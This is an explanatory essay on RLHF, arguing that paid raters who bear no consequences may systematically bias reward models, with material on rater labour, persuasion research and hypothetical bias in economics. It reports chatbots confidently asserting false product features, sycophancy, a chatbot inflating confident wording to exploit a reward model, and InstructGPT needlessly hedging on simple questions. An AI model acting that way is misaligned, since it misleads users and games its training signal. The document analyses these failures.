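# Preference ratings from people who bear no consequences, and what they do to AI training

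## What a rater does and what a rater has at stake

Companies that build AI chatbots train them partly on human opinion. They hire people, called raters, to compare answers written by a model, then adjust the model to write more of the kind raters prefer. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A rater usually did not ask the question and will never act on the answer. The asker is the person who did ask and who may act on the answer.

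Suppose a shopper asks a store's chatbot which of three televisions has 8K resolution, a very sharp picture format, and none of them does. One reply confidently states that options A and C both have it. Another admits that no option does. A paid rater, who will never buy any of the three, picks the better reply. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports replies like these from small open models, in an experiment where a language model played both the shopper and the judge. The chatbot could see the table of product features, but the shopper could not. A human rater without the table would be in the shopper's position, comparing a reply that seems to solve the problem with one that disappoints.

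### From a ranking to a trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure in detail for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI took most of its prompts from customers who were trying out earlier models on a test page, and had raters write the rest. Raters first wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the model learned to imitate those answers. For another set of about 33,000 prompts, the model produced between four and nine replies each. A rater scored each reply from 1 to 7, answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it made things up or gave harmful advice, and then ranked the replies from best to worst.

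A ranking of four replies contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36. Each pair with a winner is a preference label, which records that a rater judged one answer better than another. InstructGPT's 33,000 prompts therefore gave roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million labels, minus the ties, which OpenAI dropped. If the rater ranks the false television reply first, the label consists of the shopper's question, the false reply marked as winner and the truthful one marked as loser. It doesn't record why the rater made that choice or whether the rater knew anything about televisions.

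The labels then serve to fit a reward model, a second language model whose output is a single number, a score for a given reply to a given prompt. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets it out, every item has a hidden positive strength, and choices are a noisy reflection of those strengths. The chance that a judge prefers one item is its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Writing each strength as *e* raised to a score gives

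$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

*x* is the prompt, *y*₁ and *y*₂ are the two replies, and ≻ means "preferred to". The score of a reply is *r*(*x*, *y*), and σ is the logistic function, σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into a probability. If the scores are equal, each reply has an even chance of being preferred. A reply that scores one point higher should be preferred about 73% of the time, and two points higher about 88%. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores, which matters a good deal for which kinds of rater bias can do harm.

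Fitting means choosing the scores that make the recorded labels as probable as possible. For each label the reward model incurs a loss of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where *y*ᵥᵥ stands for the winner, written with a *w* in the formula, and the letter *l* marks the loser. Say the reward model starts out scoring both television replies equally. It then gives the rater's choice a probability of one half, and the loss is 0.69. Training lowers the loss by raising the score of the false reply and cutting the score of the truthful one. A single label of this sort barely moves anything. Thousands with the same tilt teach the reward model that a confident "yes" earns points.

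The reward model cannot do better than this, because it has nothing else to learn from. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls it "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device". InstructGPT's reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by the raters they had learned from and 69.6% of those made by raters they had not seen. Raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. So the reward models imitated raters about as well as one rater matches another, but these figures don't show whether the raters were right.

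In the last stage the chatbot writes a reply to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot to raise the quantity

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} \right]$$

The symbol 𝔼 means the average over prompts and replies. π is the probability that the chatbot now writes reply *y*, and π₀ is that probability before this stage began. The second term penalizes π for moving too far from π₀, and β (0.02 for InstructGPT) sets the size of the penalty. Some developers skip the reward model and train directly on the same labels, using a method called direct preference optimization.

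The procedure ends with the score. It doesn't take into account which television the shopper buys or how the picture looks at home.

Raters' habits do seem to pass down this chain. Ouyang and colleagues noticed that InstructGPT sometimes hedged on simple questions with one clear answer. They suspected this was partly because they had told raters to reward humility about what a reply could know. Their explanation is a guess, and the bias runs in the opposite direction from the television case, but the route is the same. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the worrying version: "A labeler may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong."

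### Who the raters are

About 40 contractors labelled the data for InstructGPT. OpenAI found them through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data company. It screened candidates by comparing their rankings and their flagging of sensitive text with its researchers' own, and set a soft cutoff of 75% agreement. Of the nineteen contractors who answered a survey, most were under 35, nearly all had a degree, and Filipinos and Bangladeshis were the largest national groups. Seventeen of them thought the pay was fair. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers collect such data, found no further public information on raters for GPT-4 or later work.

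Journalists and unions have filled part of the gap. Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that OpenAI has "thousands and thousands" of contractors improving its models. Mercor, a start-up that sells training data to AI companies, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Google works through an outside firm, GlobalLogic, which employed about 1,400 raters when The Nation (2025) wrote about them. Raters hired through staffing agencies earned around two-thirds of their colleagues' wages.

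Pay varies widely. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 American data workers by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, found a median wage of 15 dollars an hour. The job board AITraining.jobs, in *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, put the median advertised rate at 50 dollars in early December 2026, with most offers between 35 and 150. The same board's *The AI Training Rate Card* lists one platform at 300 dollars and another at 24 for specialists in law, medicine and finance. Advertised rates make the job look better paid than it is. Two-thirds of the workers in the union survey spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for that time.

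Some employers also set an estimated time for each task, and more than half of the workers who had one felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. Asked about preparation, 87% said they regularly got tasks for which they lacked adequate training. A union has an interest in such findings, and its respondents did several kinds of data work, so the percentages describe working conditions, not a rate of bad labels. But checking whether a television really has 8K resolution takes minutes that a rater short of time may not have.

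The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), followed one such worker under the name Katya. An AI interviewed her for a job at Mercor, and she had to install monitoring software on her computer. Nobody told her whose model she was training or what the project was for; managers spoke only of "the client". The project ended within days. In her next one, she graded conversations between a chatbot and real users, many of them apparently in Malaysia and Vietnam and practising their English. She judged whether the chatbot followed instructions and used a suitable tone, but she could not know whether anyone's English improved.

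Employers screen applicants, have a second worker review finished tasks, and monitor raters' screens. Cox found that several OpenAI contractors had lost their jobs for using AI to do their rating. The rules for these contractors ban ChatGPT, the writing aid Grammarly and even AI detectors on evaluation tasks, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026). These checks either compare a rater's judgement with another person's or monitor how the rater works. None compares a label with what later happened to the person who asked the question, so a rater who chose the false television reply passes if the reviewer also likes it.

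Raters therefore do have something at stake. They can lose their income for disagreeing with a reviewer or breaking the rules, but not because a response they preferred led someone to buy a bad television.

### Signals other than human labels

Language models can now provide training signals by judging responses in place of people, and Liang and colleagues note that earlier work found this to give results similar to RLHF. Developers can give the judging model a written list of principles or a detailed marking scheme. According to 凤凰网, AI companies have spent billions of dollars on professionals who write out what counts as good work in their fields. These professionals exercise their judgement at an earlier stage, but they still bear no consequences for it. For example, a financial analyst who writes the criteria for a good analysis does not invest based on the answers.

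Software is different because a computer can test whether code runs. That is a narrow kind of outcome, since code can run without errors and still do the wrong job.

Companies also collect ratings from their own users. A shopper who rates a store's chatbot has money at stake, but as far as Liang and colleagues know, the shopping and advice chatbots that learn from such ratings use the customer's immediate satisfaction. The shopper who got the false reply gives five stars and then orders the television. This immediate rating comes before the results are known, and having money at stake does not give the shopper the missing fact.

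### Four links between a rater and an outcome

A rater can be connected to an outcome in four ways, which the phrase "no consequences" lumps together. A developer could pay the rater according to the outcome, for example with a bonus for every shopper who keeps the television. The rater could see the outcome, for example by learning three weeks later that the set was only 4K. The rater could bear the outcome, having bought the set with their own money. Or the rater could decide the outcome for someone else, because the ranking affects what the chatbot tells the next shopper.

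A bonus gives the rater a motive to look up the television's resolution but no new facts, whereas telling the rater that the picture is 4K provides the fact without, by itself, creating a motive. Buying the television usually brings both, at least after delivery. If an experiment changes two of these at once, researchers cannot tell which one made the difference. They need to know because a rater who lacks motive needs different pay or more time, while one who lacks information needs to find out what happened.

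Most raters have none of the first three links, but they do have the last. That link is real, because most of InstructGPT's comparisons went to only one contractor each, to limit costs, so nobody outvoted a careless choice. It is also remote, because each choice is one of hundreds of thousands and passes through a reward model into a product that the rater may not be able to name.

OpenAI tried to strengthen that link. Its instructions for InstructGPT's final evaluations told raters, in borderline cases, to ask which output they would rather receive from an assistant helping them with the task. If two replies were similarly helpful but flawed in different ways, raters were to rank lower the one more likely to harm the end user. (When labelling the training data, raters had put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness, which arguably nudges a rater unsure about the televisions toward the wrong reply.)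 Both instructions rely on raters imagining the user's situation, which they can do only to a limited extent. Earlier in the project, raters had also marked whether an output was "potentially harmful", but OpenAI stopped asking for this because it required too much speculation about how people would use the outputs. Raters with a large bonus at stake would have had the same difficulty because, as Ouyang and colleagues say, they could not see the contexts in which a reply would appear.

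There is a good case for raters with no stake. People want a judge to be disinterested, meaning that the judge has no personal interest in the result. An employee of the company that makes option A would be a poor choice to rank the television replies. The shopper may not be ideal either, since they may have already settled on option A and hope to hear that it will do. But low pay and short task times could well make a disinterested rater uninterested, meaning bored or indifferent. The contractors who passed their rating on to an AI seem to be an example, although haste would explain their behaviour just as well.

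This raises the questions of whether labels from such raters systematically mislead training, and whether outcome-linked feedback, a training signal that depends on what happened after someone used the answer, would do better. Random errors largely cancel out over enough labels, but a shared preference for the confident "yes" does not. Even if the labels do mislead training, outcome-linked feedback might not do better, because outcomes can also be misleading. Shoppers return good televisions that don't fit the wall, and keep bad ones because they have thrown away the box.

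## Why judgement without consequences might differ

A rater could pick the false television reply because they didn't bother to check it, because it is more agreeable to approve, or because they had no way to tell it was false. Whether collecting more labels would help depends on which explanation is right.

### Too little effort

Checking takes effort, and people may do less of it when the answer doesn't affect them. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman tested this on 145 University of Missouri students in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (1981). The students heard a recording arguing that seniors should have to pass a comprehensive exam before graduating. Half were told that the university might make changes the following year, which could affect them, and half that the changes would come in ten years. Some heard strong arguments, such as that test scores had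 risen at universities with the exam. Others heard weak ones, such as that a friend of the author had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious job. The researchers attributed the recording either to a local high school class or to a commission chaired by a Princeton professor.

Afterwards the students said how far they agreed. In standardized units, where zero is about average, the results were:

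| What students heard | Exam next year | Exam in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Strong arguments, commission | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Strong arguments, high school class | 0.61 | −0.12 |
| Weak arguments, commission | −0.38 | 0.25 |
| Weak arguments, high school class | −0.58 | −0.64 |

Students who might have to sit the exam relied on the arguments and almost ignored the source, while students who would have left long before then relied mostly on the source. The students who might be affected found the high school class's strong case far more persuasive than the commission's weak one. The others found the commission's weak case slightly more persuasive, although the difference was small enough to be chance. Both groups remembered about the same number of arguments, so the unaffected students had listened but seem not to have evaluated what they heard.

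Petty and Cacioppo call the careful weighing of arguments the central route to persuasion, and reliance on surface cues the peripheral route. Other experiments, using different cues, also found that less involved people relied more on them. Chaiken (1980) found that uninvolved people were persuaded more by one argument from a likeable person than by five from an unlikeable one, while involved people were persuaded slightly more by the five. Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann found in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness* that celebrity endorsers in a magazine advertisement mattered more to readers with little involvement in the product. In a chatbot's reply, the cues could be length, tidy layout or a confident tone.

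The dissertation *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion* describes results from studies of this kind of personal stake as "somewhat unstable". MacCoun (2005), in *Comparing Legal Factfinders*, doubted that the theory applies well to mock jurors, who decide invented cases. Most of the experiments used advertising, and a mock trial is absorbing enough that people may think hard anyway. MacCoun could find no compelling reason why the reasoning of real and mock jurors should differ in kind rather than just in degree.

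That is less reassuring for raters, because the fortieth pair of chatbot replies in a shift is probably less absorbing than a trial. A difference in degree can also reverse a ranking. If raters weigh both substance and style, giving style a little more weight can change which reply they prefer.

### What is pleasant to endorse

According to the theory of expressive choice, people who bear no consequences from a choice may choose badly even when they think carefully. The effort explanation, by contrast, assumes that raters would choose well if they thought about it. Brennan and Lomasky (1994) developed the theory of expressive choice for elections in *Democracy and Decision*, and argued that fully rational voters will not consistently vote for the outcomes they prefer.

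Lomasky explained the idea to general readers in Reason's *The Booth and Consequences*. He thinks voting is mostly like cheering at a football match, which fans do because they enjoy it, not because one more voice might win the match. If a referendum proposes taxing everyone $100 to help the poor, and each voter has a 1 in 10,000 chance of deciding the result, voting yes has an expected cost of one cent. If each voter gets a dollar's worth of satisfaction from supporting the poor, the tax passes unanimously, even though every voter would have refused it if deciding alone. On these numbers, a voter switches to "no" once the chance of deciding rises above 1 in 100. Researchers can therefore test the theory's prediction that a voter's choice should change with the chance that it counts, even if the voter learns nothing new.

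Approving of a hopeful or kind reply is pleasant, and the rater bears none of the consequences if the user acts on it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) uses a similar idea to explain sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with users at the expense of truth. A rater may favour a reply because it feels supportive or spares the user embarrassment, even if the rater doesn't share the user's belief.

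The theory doesn't say what people will enjoy endorsing. Lomasky thought voting without consequences encourages malice as well as generosity, and a rater might equally enjoy marking down a smug reply. Unless researchers separately measure which replies are pleasant to approve of, the theory can fit almost any result. Ballots are also secret, whereas a second worker often reviews a rater's labels. MacCoun describes research on accountability in which people who knew their audience's views shifted their own towards them. A rater might likewise endorse whatever the reviewer seems to like.

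Some philosophers argue that even a tiny chance of deciding a result can give someone a reason to care about it. *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome* argues that voting for the sake of the result is rational if the better candidate would benefit the average person at least twice as much as voting burdens the voter, and the chance of casting the decisive vote isn't too small. The argument applies fairly well to raters. If 500,000 labels shaped the answers to 50 million questions, each label would account for 100 answers on average, which is a good reason for a public-spirited rater to take care. But raters can hardly make that calculation if their employer won't name the product.

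### Facts the rater does not have

Even a careful, public-spirited rater can choose the false reply without the table of product features. Suppose that in the rater's experience 80% of confident answers about products are true. Choosing the confident reply is then the best bet every time, but raters who reason this way all make the same mistake in the other 20% of cases, so their errors don't cancel out. Thinking harder about the wording won't tell them a television's resolution. Some relevant facts, such as how the picture looks at home, don't exist yet when the rater judges.

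Raters who lack information can make the same choices as raters who don't try. Petty and colleagues expected people to rely on surface cues when they lacked either the motivation or the ability to evaluate the arguments. So a preference for a confident tone doesn't by itself show whether raters were careless or uninformed. Sycophancy can also have more than one cause. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* suggests that raters prefer replies that confirm a user's misconception because they want to be supportive or because they share the misconception. It also conjectures that training on labels from the people who wrote the prompts would produce more sycophancy than training on labels from independent raters. If so, having a stake in the answer could make judgement worse.

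### Why an unchanged average proves little

Economists have long tested for hypothetical bias, the difference between the choices people make when money is real and when it is imaginary. In the usual experiment, some participants play for real stakes and others for hypothetical ones, and the researchers compare the two groups' averages. Several recent studies found no significant difference, and some economists have taken this as a reason to stop using real payments.

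Fitzgerald (2026), in *Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects*, argues that this is a mistake in most modern experiments, because they aim to measure the effect of some treatment, not an average. Take an experiment on whether a sustainability label makes people willing to pay more for a food. To find out whether imaginary money distorts the answer, researchers have to vary both the label and the stakes, which gives four groups. The model is

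$$Y = \alpha + \beta_1 D + \beta_2 S + \beta_3 (D \times S) + \mu$$

*Y* is what a participant would pay. *D* is 1 if the food has the label and 0 if not, *S* is 1 if the money is imaginary and 0 if it is real, and μ covers everything else. The label adds β₁ to *Y* when the money is real and β₁ + β₃ when it is imaginary, so the interaction, β₃, is the entire bias in the label's effect.

The usual experiment measures something else, the average effect of imaginary money:

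$$\beta_2 + \mathbb{E}[D]\,\beta_3$$

Here 𝔼[*D*] is the share of participants who saw the label. This sum can be zero even when β₃ is large. Suppose half the participants see the label, and imaginary money lowers offers for the unlabelled food by $1 and raises offers for the labelled food by $1. The average offer doesn't change, but the estimated effect of the label is $2 too high. If imaginary money instead adds $5 to every offer, the average is $5 too high but the estimated effect of the label is still correct.

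A bias can shift every judgement by the same amount (a level bias) or affect some options more than others (an interaction bias). An experiment that varies only the stakes cannot separate the two, and Fitzgerald found that researchers often overlook this. Two prominent studies that reported no difference between real and imaginary money had 46 citations between them by June 2025, and 15 of the citing papers used them to justify relying on purely hypothetical choices.

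Fitzgerald then re-analysed three experiments that had varied both the stakes and a treatment. In the first, participants divided five euros between themselves and a stranger. The money started either in their own envelope, so that they gave, or in the stranger's envelope, so that they took. Imaginary money raised the stranger's share by just over nine percentage points on average, but the effect differed between the two set-ups by slightly more than that. If the set-ups were equally common, imaginary money made people about 14 points more generous when taking and about 5 points more generous when giving, though the estimate of this difference was imprecise.

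The second experiment tested whether a virtual supermarket changed people's decisions to buy one of two strawberry yogurts or neither. People were 18 percentage points more likely to buy with imaginary money than with real money. Imaginary money changed the supermarket's effect by less than a third of that amount, and Fitzgerald could not distinguish that change from zero. Choices also varied less with imaginary money, which contradicts the common view that real stakes make choices less noisy. This may be partly because yes-or-no answers vary less when nearly everyone says yes.

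The third looked at anchoring, the tendency of an arbitrary number to pull people's estimates towards it. Participants gave answers about six points higher, on a scale of 0 to 100, when they could not earn a bonus. The interaction between the bonus and the anchor was 99.7% smaller. That figure exaggerates the contrast, as Fitzgerald partly concedes, because the interaction is measured per point of the anchor. Over the anchor's whole range from 0 to 100, it would come to about two points, still not distinguishable from zero. Participants also always answered the unpaid question first, so practice could explain some of the difference.

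These re-analyses show that average bias and interaction bias don't always occur together. They don't show that interaction bias is common, because none of the three found a clear one, and Fitzgerald chose them largely because their data were available. A 2024 vaccination study that Fitzgerald cites is a stronger example. People's stated willingness to get vaccinated matched their behaviour well overall, but an incentive based on donations lowered stated willingness and raised actual vaccination, so researchers who had only asked people would have dropped a policy that worked.

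A few real choices may be enough to correct the bias in hypothetical answers. *Causal Inference from Hypothetical Evaluations* combines the two kinds of data, and its method allows the bias to differ between treatments.

### The same arithmetic in preference labels

Fitzgerald doesn't discuss AI training, but a preference label also records a difference, in this case between two replies. The distinction between level and interaction bias therefore applies directly. The numbers that follow are made up to illustrate it.

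Suppose raters with nothing at stake judge each reply by its true score, plus a fixed amount *b*, plus *c* times some surface feature *f*, such as how confident it sounds:

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) + b + c\,f(y)$$

The Bradley–Terry model looks only at the gap between two scores. For replies A and B the gap is

$$\tilde r(x,A) - \tilde r(x,B) = r(x,A) - r(x,B) + c\,\big(f(A) - f(B)\big)$$

The *b* term has cancelled, so a level bias does no harm here. A rater who is generous to every reply ranks them just as a harsh one does. The *c* term remains, and it can reverse a preference. Suppose A is truly worse than B by 0.5 but has one more unit of confidence, and *c* is 1. Raters without the bias would prefer A 38% of the time. With the bias, the gap becomes +0.5 and they prefer A 62% of the time. Hiring more raters with the same bias would make the 62% estimate more precise, but the reward model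 would still score A above B.

The bias reverses only close calls. If A were worse by 2 points, one extra unit of confidence would not be enough to make raters prefer it. But in training, the chatbot can go beyond the replies that raters have compared and write ones with two or three extra units of confidence, each of which adds another point to the reward model's score. As long as each unit lowers real quality by less than one point, adding more increases the chatbot's reward, not counting the penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

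*ABC-Align* (2026) simulates the same kind of bias. Its biased labeller scores replies on 20 features with the true weights plus an extra weight in a random direction. As the extra weight grows, more labels are wrong.

### When carelessness is harmless

Pure carelessness, by contrast, shrinks the measured gap between two responses without changing their order. Suppose B is truly better than A by one point, so that attentive raters choose it 73% of the time, but raters decide 30% of labels by flipping a coin. B then wins 0.7 × 73% + 0.3 × 50%, or about 66% of the time. The reward model learns a gap of about 0.67 points instead of 1, but still ranks B higher. A developer would need a little over twice as many labels to be equally sure of the order.

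*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) uses this coin-flip model of low effort and another in which a less committed rater acts as if every gap in quality between replies were smaller. In both models, raters are still more likely to choose the better reply. But when one reply is obviously better, coin-flippers choose wrongly fairly often (15% of the time if they flip for 30% of labels), while raters of the other kind rarely do.

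Even heavy noise of this sort doesn't necessarily ruin training. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) trained models on 300,000 simulated comparisons in which random noise reversed about a third of the labels. The trend its theory predicts still appeared, though somewhat less clearly, and the theory implies that more comparisons are needed to see the trend when labels are noisy.

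All this holds only if the carelessness is unrelated to the content of the replies. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) make a similar point about stressed or exhausted raters in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. If each rater's state pushes their labels in a random direction, the effects fade as labels accumulate, but if working conditions push most raters in the same direction, the effect remains, even when the raters never influence each other. Their hypothesis is about stress, and they have not yet tested it on real labels.

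Carelessness that varies with the difficulty of the pair can bias a reward model even if no rater prefers the wrong thing. Suppose a true reply deserves two points more than a false one, and a friendly reply one point more than a cool one. Some pairs differ only in truth, others only in friendliness. Friendliness is easy to see, so raters judge it properly. Checking the truth takes time, so they flip a coin on 80% of those pairs. The true reply then wins only 58% of the time, and the reward model learns a gap of 0.3 points for truth while still learning the full point for friendliness. If it adds these gaps together, it will score a friendly false reply above a cool true one, although raters who checked would say the opposite. Collecting more labels would make the estimates more precise but would not remove this interaction bias.

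*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) also simulates errors that depend on difficulty, and its training method performed well despite them. But in that paper, a comparison was difficult when the two sides were close in strength, so mistakes did little harm. The television replies differ greatly in quality, and comparing them is difficult only because the rater has to check a fact.

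Real raters who are inconsistent seem to lean in one direction. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, studied two sets of human ratings. One person scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions, which looks like noise. But when people rated how harmful various prompts were, the more consistent half gave scores about 13 points higher than the less consistent half. Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Inconsistency also persisted among people who passed attention checks, so skipping the reading does not fully explain it. Part of the 13 points could still come from random answers, because on a prompt that deserves 90, a random score is far more likely to be too low than too high. The study did not vary anyone's stakes, so it cannot show whether consequences would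 have made these people more consistent.

### Telling the explanations apart

Giving some raters a stake would not be enough to explain why judgement without consequences might differ, because the stake could make them try harder, deter them from making a pleasant choice, or prompt them to look for the missing fact. Researchers would need to test for each of these effects and record more than the final choice.

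For the television replies, researchers could put the table of features one click away and pay half the raters for accuracy. If low effort is the problem, the paid raters should open the table more often and choose the false reply less often. The researchers could then remove the table and offer the same payment. If the raters now spend longer on each pair but do no better, they lack information, and paying them more would waste money. Printing the table next to the replies would be a poorer test, because it supplies the fact and also saves raters the effort of looking for it.

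To test expressive choice, researchers would have to ask raters both which reply is true and which is better. Raters who prefer a reply they know is false are neither lazy nor uninformed. The researchers could then tell half of these raters that their choice alone will decide which reply the next shopper gets. If expressive choice explains the preference, more of that half should switch to the truthful reply, while their reading time and their answers about the facts stay the same.

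Showing raters the same pair again a week later would help identify those who choose at random, because they would often contradict themselves. It would not catch a rater who always goes by tone, or one who holds the same false belief both times.

Some raters might read the table, know that they are deciding for a real shopper, and still pick the false reply. None of the three explanations fits these raters. They may think that encouragement helps a shopper more than accuracy does, in which case higher stakes would only make them surer of their choice.

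## What people say they would pay and what they pay

Economists have made hundreds of comparisons between what people say something is worth to them and what they pay for it. They rely on what people say because many things have no market price. Governments use surveys to value an endangered species or a clean river, and courts admit the results as evidence after oil spills. If people name different sums when they won't have to pay, those values are wrong.

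*Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment by Kang and colleagues (2011) that compared hypothetical and real purchase decisions. Participants first answered a survey, which the researchers used to set prices. They then lay in a brain scanner, looked at pictures of watches, backpacks and other ordinary products, each with a fixed price, and decided whether to buy. The hypothetical choices had no consequences, but for the real ones, the researchers randomly picked one product that the participant had agreed to buy, and the participant had to buy it with the money earned for taking part. Participants didn't know in advance which "yes" would count, so they had reason to take each one seriously.

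When a product was worth more to participants than its price, they decided faster with real money than in hypothetical choices. The same brain areas were active in both kinds of choice, but more strongly in real ones. If stakes affected people only by making them deliberate longer, real choices should have taken more time, though stakes may also make people concentrate harder and finish sooner.

Researchers usually measure hypothetical bias by dividing the average amount people say they would pay by the average amount they pay. If people say $30 and pay $20, the ratio is 1.5. Murphy, Allen and colleagues report in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* that in early studies, stated values for hunting permits consistently exceeded actual ones, while stated values for pints of strawberries matched what people paid.

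### Why the averages differ

List and Gallet pooled 29 studies in 2001 and concluded that people overstate values by a factor of about 3. Murphy and colleagues pooled 28 studies, with 83 comparisons, and found that the ratio of stated to actual value averaged 2.60 but had a median of only 1.35. The typical overstatement was modest, but the ratios ranged from 0.76 to 25.08, and a few extreme ones raised the average.

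Murphy and colleagues also objected to some of List and Gallet's data. Two very high ratios came from one study of how much money people would accept to give something up, which used an auction for the real values and an open question for the stated ones. Murphy and colleagues included only studies that measured willingness to pay, in money, and used the same procedure for real and stated values. Their mean was still close to List and Gallet's, so most of the gap between "about 3" and 1.35 comes from comparing a mean with a median.

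*Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* (Atozou, Tamini and colleagues, 2019) updated earlier estimates of the ratio of stated to actual payments, using 87 studies and 462 comparisons. The mean ratio was 2.11 and the median was 1.41. Plain surveys averaged 2.52 and surveys in which researchers tried to correct the bias averaged 1.42, so the overall mean depends partly on how many of each a meta-analysis includes.

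The bias looks smaller for consumer goods alone. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) estimates it at 21% on average, based on 115 effect sizes from 77 studies. This may be because people find familiar goods easier to price. But Atozou and colleagues found almost the same median ratio for private goods (1.41) as for public goods such as conservation (1.39), so the selection of studies and the statistical method probably matter too.

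The bias seems to be larger for expensive things. In one model by Murphy and colleagues, a stated value of $10 corresponds to an actual payment of about $10, while a stated value of $32.50 corresponds to a payment of about half the stated amount. Schmidt and Bijmolt also found more bias for higher-valued products. Part of this pattern is unavoidable, since stated values are sometimes high because people overstated them.

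The result also depends on what stated values are compared with. Zawojska and Czajkowski (2015), in *Re-examining empirical evidence on contingent valuation*, cite an analysis of 616 comparisons in which stated values were on average 11% lower than other estimates. Researchers had inferred those estimates from behaviour, such as what people spend on travelling to a forest, so the estimates contained errors too.

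All these figures concern how much people would pay. Someone who tripled every value would still rank the goods correctly.

### Choosing between described options

Choice experiments come closest to preference labelling. Respondents see two or more options described by the same list of features and pick one, often with the possibility of taking none. Economists then estimate how much each feature contributed, typically with the same logistic curve that turns preference labels into a reward model. For a steak, a simple version is

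$$P(\text{buy}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta t - \lambda c)$$

Here *t* is 1 if the steak is guaranteed tender and 0 if not, and *c* is its price. β is the weight people give to tenderness, λ is the weight they give to each dollar, and α is their general inclination to buy a steak. Tenderness is worth β/λ dollars, and a typical person would pay at most (α + β)/λ dollars for a tender steak.

Suppose that with real money α is 3, β is 1 and λ is 0.5. People would then pay up to $6 for a plain steak and $8 for a tender one. If imaginary money raises α to 5, the figures become $10 and $12. Both are $4 too high, but tenderness is still worth $2. When people choose between the two steaks, α cancels, just as a level bias does in preference labels.

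Haghani and colleagues report that in Lusk and Schroeder's (2004) study of ribeye steaks, people making hypothetical choices exaggerated how often they would buy and how much they would pay in total, but showed no significant bias in how they valued individual features. A study of salmon had the same result. In a survey about donations to restore land after wildfires, the share of people who chose to donate was three times as high when the money was imaginary.

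This is encouraging for preference labels, because raters usually choose between two replies without saying whether they would want either. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, since a small study can easily miss a real change in the value of one feature. Hypothetical and real choices also tend to differ in how random they are. Extra randomness shrinks α, β and λ by the same proportion, so the trade-offs stay the same, as they do when raters are careless.

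In other studies, people made different trade-offs when the choice was real. Johansson-Stenman and Svedsäter found that imaginary money distorted the value people placed on individual features when they chose between donations to a wildlife campaign, but not when they chose between vouchers. They suggested that people enjoy seeing themselves as good, which resembles the theory of expressive choice. Aoki and colleagues gave people information about food additives. Information about taste influenced people more if they had to buy and eat the food, while information about health risks influenced them more if they only answered a survey. Because of this interaction bias, people could prefer a healthy but bland product in a survey and buy a tastier one in the shop. Raters might likewise give a reply more credit for its warnings than a user in a hurry would.

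Sometimes people understate what they would pay. In a laboratory study of unexpected waiting, the stated value of avoiding the wait was 70% of the real value. In another experiment, people paid more to avoid eating something unpleasant when they would otherwise have had to eat it. One explanation is that people who are comfortable underestimate how strongly discomfort will affect them. A rater who has never followed bad instructions halfway through a repair may similarly underestimate how much trouble those instructions cause.

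Haghani and colleagues reviewed 57 choice-experiment studies. Eleven of 18 consumer studies and nearly all the transport studies found strong evidence of bias, while seven of ten health studies found little or none. All the health studies compared the same people's stated and actual choices. This could hide some of the bias, because people may try to act consistently with what they said earlier, but Schmidt and Bijmolt found more bias in comparisons of this kind.

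Real money does not guarantee good choices either. Luchini and Watson told participants what each feature was worth in cash, so they could find the best option by arithmetic. Participants still could not, or did not, combine the values to pick the most profitable options. Neither real payments nor displaying the values more prominently made their choices more reliable.

Researchers disagree about whether choosing produces less bias than naming a price. Murphy and colleagues found less bias with choice formats, as did Penn and Hu's analysis of 131 studies, *Understanding Hypothetical Bias* (2018). Schmidt and Bijmolt found more bias with methods that infer prices indirectly than with those that ask for a price. The analyses group methods differently, and Murphy and colleagues counted a plain yes-or-no question as a choice. They also measure errors in price, and people who overstate their inclination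 to buy raise the measured price even if they rank the options correctly.

### Warnings, doubts and oaths

The second part of *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*, by Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues, reviews 56 tests of remedies for hypothetical bias. The most common is cheap talk, a script that respondents read before the survey. In it, researchers describe the bias, suggest why it occurs, and ask respondents to answer as they would in real life.

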